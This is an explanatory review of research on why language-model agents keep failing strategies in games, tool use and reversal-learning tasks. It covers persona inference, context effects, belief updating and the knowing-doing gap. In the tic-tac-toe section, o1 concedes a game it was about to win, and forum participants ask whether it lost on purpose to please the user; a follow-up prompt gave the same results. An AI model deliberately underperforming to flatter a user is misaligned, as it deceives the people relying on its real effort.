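# Why AI agents keep a losing strategy: evidence from games, tools, search and research tasks

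## What it means to fail to change course, and what might explain it

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many turns and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. These agents write software, search document collections, play games and run machine-learning experiments, and they often continue with an approach after repeated evidence that it is failing. People do this too. Psychologists call it *perseveration* when someone keeps choosing an option after it has stopped being the better one, and organisational researchers call it *escalation of commitment* when a manager puts more money into a losing project. It is unclear whether agents persist for the same reasons, because several different mechanisms would produce the same record of failure.

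In an invented example, two players share a pile of ten stones. They take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A language model moves first and plays four games in one session against a program that makes no mistakes.

| Game | Stones left after each move | The agent's comment after losing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 4, 3, 0 | "Close. I'll keep taking a lot early." |
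| 2 | 7, 4, 3, 0 | "Same plan next time, with more care at the end." |
| 3 | 7, 4, 2, 0 | "Whoever has to move with four stones left loses." |
| 4 | 7, 4, 1, 0 | "I had to move with four stones left again." |

The agent opens every game by taking three stones. Taking two would win because it leaves eight. Whatever the opponent then takes, the agent can reduce the pile to four, and on its next move to zero. By the end of the third game, the agent has written down the fact it needs to work this out, but it still opens the fourth game by taking three and loses.

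The model only produces text. A *harness*, the software around the model, assembles its input, carries out its moves and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action, including the record of earlier turns. Most harnesses build that record in the simplest way, by appending each action exactly as the model wrote it, followed by whatever came back. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) sets out this procedure step by step. So at the start of the fourth game, the context contains the full record of three defeats, partly in the agent's own words.

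The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, so any improvement between games comes from *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour caused by information in the context. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for any case in which earlier text makes later text easier to predict. By that definition, a model can learn from the three defeats and play no better, because it may have become better at predicting the next move of a losing player.

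### Repetition, adjustment and strategy switch

In the second game, the agent repeats every move from the first. In the third and fourth, it makes an *adjustment* by trying a different second move, but keeps its approach of taking many stones early. A *strategy switch* would mean changing the approach itself, for instance by counting backwards from the end of the game. An agent fails to change course when it keeps a strategy that the evidence no longer supports, whether or not it repeats its earlier actions.

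Automatic checks for stuck agents mostly look for repetition because it is easy to count. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags an agent that calls the same tool with identical arguments for three or more consecutive turns. That rule would not flag any of the four stone games. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often an agent takes the same action in the same state, because repeating an action can be useful once the state has changed. This check could catch the opening move, since "take three from ten" occurs four times.

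*TIDE* (2026) looks for loops, in which an agent returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle, and treats a low loop rate as a sign that the agent is trying to alter its strategy. The stone game shows why this inference is unreliable. Only the second game is a loop. The agent takes new paths in the third and fourth games, so the loop rate falls even though the strategy stays the same.

To count switches directly, researchers must first decide which choices belong to the strategy, and they decide this differently. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, study agents that train other language models. They count a switch when the agent changes the training algorithm, the data source or the sequence of training stages. They class everything else (bug fixes, learning rates, data formatting) as execution, which lets them attribute part of a shortfall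 in score to strategy and part to execution. *TraceML* (2026), also about machine-learning work, defines a "pivot" as an edit to the backbone (the underlying model), the representation, the objective or the validation scheme. A new data source is therefore a switch under the first definition but is not listed in the second.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) count a document-searching agent as having switched when at least one of its searches returns mostly documents from the productive line of inquiry. Their measure depends on what the search tool returns, so an agent that tried a new direction with badly chosen keywords would count as not having switched. This makes switch rates hard to compare across studies.

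### When carrying on is right

Feedback is often noisy. An option that wins 70% of the time still has a 9% chance of losing two tries in a row, and a player who dropped it whenever that happened would do worse than one who stayed. The number of losses that justifies a switch depends on the odds and can be calculated for simple games.

Switching strategies also has downsides, and the obvious reaction to bad news can be the more expensive one. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates an import business in which a congested port delays shipments for weeks. In these episodes, a manager who reacts by freezing orders until the congestion clears ends up paying more, because goods ordered during the congestion arrive as it clears.

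Then there is the good plan with a bug in it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort the errors that software tools return by the action each calls for:

- After a dropped connection or a rate limit, the agent should make the same call again, provided that repeating it is safe. (If the first call did go through, a second one may duplicate an order or a payment.)
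- After an error that names a wrong value, it should correct the value and call again.
- After a refusal for lack of permission, it should stop and tell the user.
- Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

Only some of these failures justify abandoning a strategy. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes two opposite faults. Under-persistence is when an agent doesn't keep trying long enough to recover from a setback, and over-persistence is when it keeps correcting work that was already good enough.

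Calling a particular case a failure requires a standard of comparison. One candidate is an ideal learner, a program that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and acts on them. Deb and Krishnan insist that such a learner must receive only the observations the agent received. If it can also read the hidden state of the world, the agent's shortfall combines failures to learn something with failures to act on what it had learned, and the two need different remedies. They disclose that their own ideal learner still has one advantage, because it has the exact probabilities by which the simulated world changes, while the agent has only a description in words.

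Human performance is a second, less demanding standard, because people also get stuck on old strategies. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, cites the Einstellung effect, the psychological term for people's habit of sticking to a learned solution when a better one is available. An agent could therefore match human performance and still have this habit.

Researchers can also compare copies of the same run. Lim and colleagues split a run in progress and tell one copy to switch strategy, while the other continues as it chooses with the same remaining budget. Ye changes the reliable tool in some copies of a session and keeps it the same in a control copy, so that ordinary drift in the agent's habits isn't mistaken for a reaction to the change. Telling one copy to switch shows quite directly how much the switch helped or hurt, but not whether the agent had enough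 evidence to choose it, since the instruction came from outside the run.

### Candidate explanations

A model may keep losing because it infers from its record that it is a weak player. A *persona* is the character that a model's text implies or its instructions assign, including its competence, aims and attachments. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters as it trains to predict human text, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. If the context shows a player losing three games in a row, the most likely continuation may be a fourth loss. This effect should be strongest in a model trained only to predict text. A chat assistant already has a competent character to play, and three losses are weak evidence against that competence. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's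 behaviour their account covers.

The context may simply be too long. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information as the amount of text grows. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) holds, as its title announces, that length does harm by itself. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames competing content, at least for looking up facts, and the argument starts from how a model distributes attention. The share that falls on the relevant piece of text is

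$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the relevance score of that piece and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. Suppose a thousand other pieces each score ten points lower. The relevant one keeps about 96% of the attention. Now put in two rivals that score as high as it does, and its share falls to a third. An agent's failed attempts look a lot like its good ones, so they are plausible rivals. Sheer length is a poor explanation for the stone game, whose whole record fits on a page.

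A closely related possible explanation is that an agent's earlier errors lead to more errors because they remain in its context. One way this could happen is *copying*, the tendency to produce a string again because it already appears in the context. Gumaan separates two effects of a harness recording a failed action. Having the action's exact text in the context makes that text easier to produce again, while the error message should make it less likely. If the first effect is larger, the agent repeats the action even though it has read the message correctly. *Self-conditioning* is the broader tendency to make more errors of any kind because the context contains the agent's earlier ones. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with two error rates per step, a low one for a clean context and a higher one after a failed attempt. Small differences in the error rate add up over a long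 task. An agent with a 1% error rate completes twenty steps without a mistake 82% of the time, compared with 36% for an agent with a 5% rate.

*Own-answer bias*, also called sycophancy toward earlier outputs, means keeping an answer more readily because the model itself gave it, even if it invested nothing in reaching it. The *sunk-cost effect* means continuing because of what the agent has already put in, such as searches, computing time or, in a simulated company, money. Xiao and Yu trace the human version to research on personal responsibility for a losing course of action, and responsibility makes the two explanations similar. A manager who inherits a half-finished project could still show the sunk-cost effect, but not own-answer bias, because someone else decided to spend the money.

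Losses may also teach the agent less than wins do. Psychologists use the terms *win-stay* and *lose-shift* for the rates at which a player repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss, and a weak learner from losses has a low lose-shift rate. A simple model makes the consequence exact. Let the player keep an estimate $V$ of how often an option wins, and after each try move it a fraction of the way toward the result, by $\alpha_+$ after a win and $\alpha_-$ after a loss. For an option that wins with probability $p$, the upward and downward moves balance at

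$$V = \frac{\alpha_+\,p}{\alpha_+\,p + \alpha_-\,(1-p)}.$$

With a learning rate of $\alpha_+ = 0.3$ for better-than-expected outcomes and $\alpha_- = 0.1$ for worse-than-expected ones, the estimated win rate of an option that wins 30% of the time settles at 56%, and more experience will not correct it. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) attributes such an asymmetry to language models and ties it to agency, so it should appear only when the learner is presented as having made the choice.

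Finally, the agent may see the problem and fail to act on it. In the third stone game it writes the correct diagnosis, but in the fourth it takes three stones anyway. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the established name for this, the *knowing-doing gap*. Lim and colleagues draw a similar distinction, asking whether an agent lacks the experience to recognise a failing strategy, lacks the reasoning to weigh an alternative, or does not decide to switch. A written diagnosis is imperfect evidence that the agent saw the problem, since a model can produce a correct sentence that has little influence on its next move.

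### What each explanation predicts

Nearly all of these explanations fit the four games. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter can alter the record or the instructions and let the agent play a fifth game. Altering the record is easy because a context is only text. The experimenter can write the earlier turns and present them to the model as if they had already happened, which is called a *prefilled history*. In the table, "helps" means that the agent leaves the failing strategy more often than it would without the change.

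| Explanation | Neutral text of equal length replaces the failed work | The work is someone else's | The agent has a new role | The context is empty | An order to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Helps | Helps | Helps most | Helps, if the role came from the record | Agent obeys, but may play badly |
| Context too long | No change | No change | No change | Helps | Helps, if the order comes last |
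| Errors or strings to copy | Helps | No change | No change | Ends the pull, but the first choice may return | Weak, if the order quotes the failed action |
| Own-answer bias | Helps | Helps | No change | Helps | Helps |
| Sunk-cost effect | Helps | Helps, if responsibility matters | Helps, if the new role made no investment | Helps | Helps |
| Weak learning from losses | Little change | May help | No change | Preference goes, but can form again | Helps, perhaps briefly |
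| Sees the problem, does not act | No help | Little change | Little change | No help; the diagnosis goes too | Helps most |

Replacing the record of losses with neutral text is the cleanest of these tests because it holds length fixed. An ideal learner would switch less often after the replacement, since the losses were its reason to switch. If an agent switches more often instead, the harm the record did outweighed the value of its information.

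Emptying the context is harder to interpret because it removes the context's length, the strings the agent may have been copying, its earlier answer and the record of what it has spent, all at once. It also puts the agent back in the situation where it first went wrong, and Gumaan points out that a model that always picks its most likely action will then make the same choice again. So an agent that returns to its failing strategy after a fresh start may still have been copying from its context before the reset.

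Giving the agent a new role also adds new text. Telling it that it is a master player may change its persona, or may just work as an instruction to think harder. Attributing the failed work to someone else is a narrower change, but a harness that does this by moving the work from the agent's turns into a user's message also changes the format.

Almost every explanation in the table predicts that ordering the agent to switch will help, so an improvement after the order does little to distinguish between them. An order such as "count backwards from the last stone" also tells the agent what the better strategy is, as well as telling it to switch. The result is more informative if the agent had already received the same idea as a suggestion and declined it. If it then carries out the order competently, it was able to play the other strategy all along, and its failure to switch cannot be explained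 by ignorance of the alternative.

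## Losing the same game again and again

RohanS, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe in one conversation by using the same strategy. The strategy was to create a fork, a position with two lines that each need one more mark, so the opponent can block only one. o1, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers, had all the earlier games in its context, and RohanS urged it more and more strongly to try something new. It varied its moves, but seemingly at random, and some of the new ones were mirror images of moves that had already lost. In the last game, o1 finally made the right move. RohanS then deliberately left one of o1's lines open and made another fork, and o1 conceded when it was one move from winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, did much the same over fewer games.

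Someone in the discussion wondered whether the losses in the chat history were teaching the model to lose. Another commenter replied that for a base model, one trained only to predict text, the answer was probably yes. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A base model continues a transcript the way its author would probably have continued it, so its choice of move depends on what sort of player it takes the author to be.
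2. A lost game is evidence about that player. Correct play at tic-tac-toe never loses, so a player who loses must be making mistakes.
3. The model therefore predicts the moves of a weak player. These lose, and the new loss joins the context as further evidence.
4. Play stays the same or gets worse with every game.

The commenter added that the model underneath may still be learning the game, especially if the human corrects its mistakes. But while it was predicting a bad player, it would have no reason to use what it had learned.

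For trained assistants, which already have a competent character to play, the reply was less definite. Some invented numbers show how far that character protects them. Suppose a weak player loses 90% of games against this opponent and a competent one loses 20%. After $k$ losses in a row,

$$\frac{P(\text{weak}\mid k\text{ losses})}{P(\text{competent}\mid k\text{ losses})} = \frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{competent})}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^k.$$

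A base model that starts out undecided assigns 99% probability to the weak player after three losses. An assistant that starts at 0.1% reaches only 8% after three losses, but 89% after six. By this calculation, assistant training delays the effect, but a long enough losing streak brings it back. However, the formula treats each loss as independent evidence, and six losses to the same trick are hardly independent. The commenter guessed that an assistant would improve at tic-tac-toe over a decent number of games before it started getting worse.

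The reply also proposed a test, which is to insert a message into the transcript that congratulates the human on beating the first-level AI and announces a Tic-Tac-Toe Master as the next opponent. It predicted that with more games in the context, the first-level AI would play worse and the Master would play better. That pattern would rule out the explanation that the message merely tells the model to think harder, because such an instruction should help about as much with no games in the context as with ten.

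One participant in the thread tried something similar. After the model lost a first game, the participant told it that it was the most capable AI in the world and that the task was trivial, and it drew the second. When the participant regenerated one of its replies in that second game, the model lost. Another participant wondered whether o1 was losing on purpose to please the user, but a prompt that asked for the best possible play, to test a game engine, gave the same results.

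A more basic objection is that these models were bad at tic-tac-toe to begin with. Somani (2024) won every game against GPT-4o and Claude Opus, although both models understood the goal and could analyse positions. If a model loses its first game, when it has no earlier losses to imitate, the second and third losses need no special explanation. To support the persona argument, RohanS's report would have to show that the model's play got worse from a known starting level, and it doesn't.

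Models of that period could also miss the reason they kept losing until they were given a hint. *The Rock Paper Scissors eval*, an informal write-up, describes a game in which the human chooses after seeing the model's choice, so the model can never win. GPT-4o, o1-preview and several Gemini models didn't work out why they kept losing, even though o1-preview used 2,221 tokens on strategy. Once told that they couldn't win, o1-preview and GPT-4o recognised the trick. The hint revealed that the problem was the game rather than their moves, so their failure can be explained by their not looking for the cause, without assuming a weak character.

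### A chess model that plays down to its opening

The closest direct test of the persona argument used chess and very small models. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Although neither network was given the rules, the larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored about 70% against the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program (a draw counts as half a win).

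The networks were given only moves, but Lichess also records each player's Elo rating, a measure of strength. To test whether the model estimated strength anyway, Karvonen used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). The probe classified White's rating as either below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights.

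Karvonen then started games with 20 random moves, and the larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. The model may have been predicting weak play, since people who open with 20 random moves are probably terrible at chess and a good predictor should expect more terrible moves from them. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation over the alternative that the model had only learned superficial patterns that didn't carry over to strange positions.

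Karvonen then changed the estimate without changing the text. This involved averaging the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then taking the difference between the two averages. The result is a "skill" direction, a list of 512 numbers that can be added to the activations while the model plays. Each score below comes from 5,000 games.

| Model and opening | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
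|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the direction restored half of the performance the larger model had lost after the random opening. In normal games, the model gained less than three points. We would expect this contrast from the persona argument, because a direction that simply improved the model's chess should have helped in both cases. But Karvonen gives another possible reason for the small gain. The average player in the training data was already stronger than the model, so there was little room to improve by imitating someone better.

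*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's write-up, leaves open what happened to the other half. The model may struggle in unfamiliar positions, or the method may be too crude to bring out all its ability. Adding too little of the direction changes nothing, while adding too much makes the model output random characters. Random moves alone don't seem to make skill irrelevant. In a check posted in the online discussion of the work, a stronger level of Stockfish beat a weaker one 81.2% of the time both with and without them.

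This is good evidence that a model trained only on games estimates the players' strength and plays accordingly. It doesn't test the loop in the tic-tac-toe argument, because the model's context held only one game, not a series of its own defeats, and the signs of weakness were random moves that the experimenter had supplied for both sides.

The write-up also distinguishes base models from assistants. When asked how to "sporgle a morgle", GPT-3 made up an answer, because a nonsense question is usually followed by more nonsense. It could flag such questions when its prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to them. Later assistants, trained on examples of the behaviour their makers wanted, don't need the prompt. By analogy, a chess model trained further to win might not go on playing badly after a bad opening.

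### Ten games of group guessing

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) used a cooperative game to measure whether an assistant gets better or worse over a series of games, which Karvonen's experiment can't show. Two to seventeen players each submit a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see one another's guesses. After every round they all receive the same feedback, either the direction of the error ("too low") or both its direction and size ("too low by 25"). A game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds. Each session has ten games, which alternate between the two kinds of feedback.

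The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most were tested both with and without reasoning before each guess. All of them had the results of every earlier round and game in their context. The models played 18 sessions with the same targets and group sizes as the human groups in an experiment published in 2011.

Maini and colleagues fitted a line to the number of rounds each group needed from its first game to its fifth with each kind of feedback. Human groups improved by 0.91 rounds per game when they knew only the direction of the error, and by 0.57 when they knew its size. With directional feedback, the models' average trends ranged from improving by 0.39 rounds per game to getting worse by 0.31, and none was clearly different from zero. With numerical feedback, most models again showed no clear trend, but Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning got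 worse by 0.89 rounds per game.

A flat line can appear even when a model plays well. In groups of two or three with directional feedback, every model condition needed fewer rounds on average than the human groups. The 15-round limit can also produce a flat line. Llama 3.3 without reasoning never solved a numerical game in the medium or large groups, so its score could not get worse.

The models changed their guesses too often. No model player kept the same number through a whole game, while 19% of the people in the largest groups did, which left the other players with fewer changing guesses to adjust to. Model groups also overcorrected. With numerical feedback, they changed their total by an average of 1.39 times the error, compared with 0.77 times for human groups. At those rates, if a total was 100 too low, a model group's next total would be about 39 too high and a human group's would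 be 23 too low.

So a player can change its action after almost every failure and still not learn from failing. These models had a near-maximal lose-shift rate within each game, but they reacted to errors in much the same way from game to game. A check for repeated actions would not have detected this problem.

Maini and colleagues told the models to develop consistent roles and adapt their reactions to the group, but most of them then took longer to reach the target. The researchers changed the behaviour more directly by using reinforcement learning to reward another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason. The rate at which it kept its guess rose from near zero to near 100%, but groups often did best with versions from the middle of the training.

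The harness may have held the models back. When they reasoned before guessing, it saved only the numbers they guessed, to keep the context short. A model that worked out in the third game that it should hold still therefore had no record of this in the fourth, whereas people could remember their conclusions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that guessed without reasoning had no reasoning to lose and didn't reliably improve either.

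The flat curves are weak evidence against the persona argument, which predicts a decline as failures pile up. The evidence is weak because we can infer less about any one player from a group's failure than from a lost game of tic-tac-toe.

### Predicting the opponent and playing badly anyway

The tic-tac-toe reply suggested that a model could learn more about a game than its play shows. An earlier study, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found evidence of a similar gap in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose one of two options. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different options, neither gets any points. The partner alternated between the options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its preferred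 option in every round, so it matched its partner only half the time and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the partner's pattern.

When Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. When they had it make this prediction before choosing its own move, it began to alternate from round five, which raised the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched from 50% to 80%. Prompting GPT-4 to predict first also improved its coordination with human partners in an experiment with 195 participants.

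*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for this gap inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game: repeated two-option games against an opponent with fixed probabilities, a variant of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word. Sobotka and colleagues used linear probes, as Karvonen had, to estimate what the player couldn't see, such as the opponent's probabilities or hidden card, from the activations just before the model picks its action. They call this estimate the model's *internal belief*. In four of five tasks, it was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked.

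The first weak link is between observation and belief. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, and $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that type $z$ takes action $a$. If $b_t(z)$ is the belief in type $z$ after round $t$, Bayes' rule requires that

$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}.$$

In one of the study's prompts, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each A should therefore multiply the odds of the second type by 2.25, whatever the round. Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount early in the game and by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct updates fell below half its starting value by round ten. A player that updates this way gives too much weight to its early impressions. Context length is unlikely to be the cause, because ten short rounds contain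 little text.

More of the lost payoff comes from models failing to act on their beliefs. In the two-option games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best action given its own internal belief. In about 95% of games, this was more than the model actually earned. Llama 3.1 70B would have gained 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true probabilities.

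The probe may have been reading a tally of the opponent's past moves, so "belief" may be the wrong word. The task mostly requires counting those moves, and a simple predictor that saw only the game's history did almost as well as the probe. But the models' stated estimates also supported better play than the models managed, so the gap doesn't depend on how one interprets the activations.

Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. When A was the best action, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less reliable when the best action was B. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This is less encouraging than Akata and colleagues' result with GPT-4, perhaps because the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. For GPT-5.4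 mini, a newer model that OpenAI released in 2026, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

A model that reasons before acting can also get stuck by reaching the right conclusion and then abandoning it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers from Columbia University and MQube Cognition tracked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning sentence by sentence through 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. One opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move. In almost half of the rounds against this opponent, the model was wrong about which opponent it faced by the end of its reasoning. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning.

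The mistake reinforces itself because once the model defects, tit-for-tat defects back and starts to look like an opponent that always defects. The model saw only the last ten rounds, so after ten rounds of mutual defection it could tell the two kinds of opponent apart only by risking some cooperation. Its confidence rose over the game whether or not it was right, which made it less likely to take that risk.

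Agents built on Google's Gemini Pro were also reluctant to experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026). They changed their actions very slowly when told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds. The paper gives no rate for this, and the outcome depended on a random first move.

### The persona explanation in current assistants

None of these experiments shows that a current assistant keeps losing because its record leads it to play the part of a weak player. The strong evidence for that effect comes from a chess model with no assistant training. The studies of assistants attribute much of the bad play to overreaction to feedback, shrinking belief updates, a preference for one letter, and evidence that the player's own moves created. Sobotka and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in base versions of their models. If inferred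 weakness were the main cause of those patterns, the base versions should have done clearly worse, although their records weren't losing streaks.

Prompts that assign a role are only indirect evidence. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a "magic prompt" that tells ChatGPT it is a grandmaster, and rates the resulting play as about that of a decent club player who can't see the board. It does not test the same prompt without the grandmaster role. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) cites earlier work that gives little reason to expect a large benefit, including a paper whose title states that personas in system prompts "do not improve performances of large language models". A role that someone assigns at the start, like the executive in studies of escalating investment, also differs from one that a model infers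 from its own defeats.

Researchers could test this convincingly by giving an assistant prefilled histories of equal length, some in which its player loses and some in which its player wins. They could then use a probe like Karvonen's to see whether the assistant's estimate of that player's skill falls after the losses. If adding a skill direction restored the assistant's play after losses but had little effect after wins, the persona explanation would have the same kind of support in assistants as it already has in chess.

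## Choosing between two options after the odds reverse

A player that keeps losing at tic-tac-toe may just be bad at tic-tac-toe. Psychologists have a task that largely takes skill out of the question. In *reversal learning*, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which wins more often, and at some point the odds swap without notice. All the player needs is its own record of wins and losses. (An agent faces a similar problem when a tool it relies on stops working partway through a session.)

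In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave this task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. The model played a space explorer choosing between planets E and V for 250 trials, and gained or lost 100 gold coins on each trial. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that the better planet might change several times, and that even the better planet sometimes brings a loss. Before each choice, the model received the full list of its earlier choices and their outcomes, and it had to answer with a single letter.

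The game has three hidden states. In the first, planet E wins 80% of the time and planet V wins 20%. In the second, these odds are swapped, and in the third, each planet wins half the time. A state ends once the player has picked the target planet in seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials. The target is the better planet or, in the tied state, the one that was worse in the previous state. Each model played 200 sessions on each of two schedules. The fixed schedule cycles from E better to tied to V better, while the random schedule picks the next state at random from the other two.

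Wang and colleagues measured lose-shift only between neighbouring trials in the same state. They also used two measures of what happens after a change:

- *Perseveration length* is the number of trials in a row on which the player goes on choosing the planet that used to be better.
- *Regret* is the chance of winning that the player gives up by choosing the worse planet, added up over the phase. One wrong choice at 80/20 odds gives up 0.6 of a win, which the paper converts to 60 coins.

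| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.035 | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.038 | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.235 | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.210 | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.241 | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.209 | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
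| Humans | Separate study | 0.495 | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. They changed their choice after a loss much less often than people did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models under-react to losses. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how often a player should change after a loss.

### How many losses justify a switch

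Leave the tied state aside and suppose the player is on the planet it believes to be better. If it is right, a loss has a probability of 0.2. If the odds have reversed, a loss has a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, each loss therefore multiplies the odds of a reversal by four:

$$\frac{P(\text{reversed}\mid\text{loss})}{P(\text{not reversed}\mid\text{loss})} = \frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{not reversed})}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}.$$

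Phases last at most 16 trials and can end after about half that, so 1 to 12 is a reasonable starting guess for the odds that a reversal has just happened. One loss raises them to 4 to 12, or 1 to 3. The planet is still probably the better one, and the player should stay. A second loss in a row raises the odds to 4 to 3, and now it should leave. (This ignores the small chance that the odds reverse between the two losses. Including it doesn't change either decision.)

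A player following this two-loss rule has a lose-shift rate well below one, because it deliberately sits through the first loss of every run. If it loses each trial with probability $q$, the share of its losses that trigger a switch is

$$\frac{q}{1+q},$$

which comes to 0.17 on the better planet, 0.33 in the tied state and 0.44 on the worse planet. Gemini-3's and GPT-5.2's rates, between 0.21 and 0.24, are within that range, though on the low side. DeepSeek's 0.04 is far below it. The human rate of 0.495 is *above* it, so people were too quick to leave, and this seems to have cost them something. Their regret was higher than Gemini-3's on the random schedule, and their wins were almost the same.

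Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 look worse on perseveration. After a direct reversal, a player following the two-loss rule leaves the old planet after an average of $(1+q)/q^2 \approx 2.8$ trials, where $q = 0.8$ is the chance of a loss there. People took about that long, but the two models took more than seven trials even on the fixed schedule. A player can have an ordinary lose-shift rate and still be slow to switch after a reversal, because the rate averages over all losses.

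How many losses justify a switch also depends on how noisy the outcomes are. If the better option never loses, a single loss proves that something has changed. People playing a version like this in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) switched after 96% of their losses, and macaques after 71%. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) instead tested models on two options whose odds of winning stayed at 75% and 25%. At the least random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 1% or 2% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 10%. They scored close to the best possible result of about 75 wins in 100 trials. Almost never switching after a loss was right in that task, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the reversal task much as if the odds were still fixed.

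In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested reversals without noise in a more demanding task. Players saw one of four nonsense words and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $5 or $25, and a wrong one earned nothing. When the hidden rule changed, the correct answers to all four words flipped together, so a player who understood this could correct the other three after one error. Some sessions showed this inference, and in those, accuracy on the next trial recovered to more than 90% for people and about 80% for models.

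Models inferred the change significantly less often than people did. When they didn't infer it, they recovered slowly, apparently relearning one word at a time. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally did better than the open Llama and Qwen models. Among the open models, larger ones inferred the change more often. Models inferred the change in some runs but not others, which is evidence against a general inability to use negative feedback.

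### Problems with the perseveration figures

No phase lasts more than 16 trials, yet DeepSeek's average perseveration is 19.6 trials on one schedule and 27.4 on the other. This can happen because the formula counts trials until the player first leaves the old planet, even if the phase ends before then. If a player never switches, its count can span several phases, including ones in which its planet is the better one again. A few such sessions would raise the average a lot.

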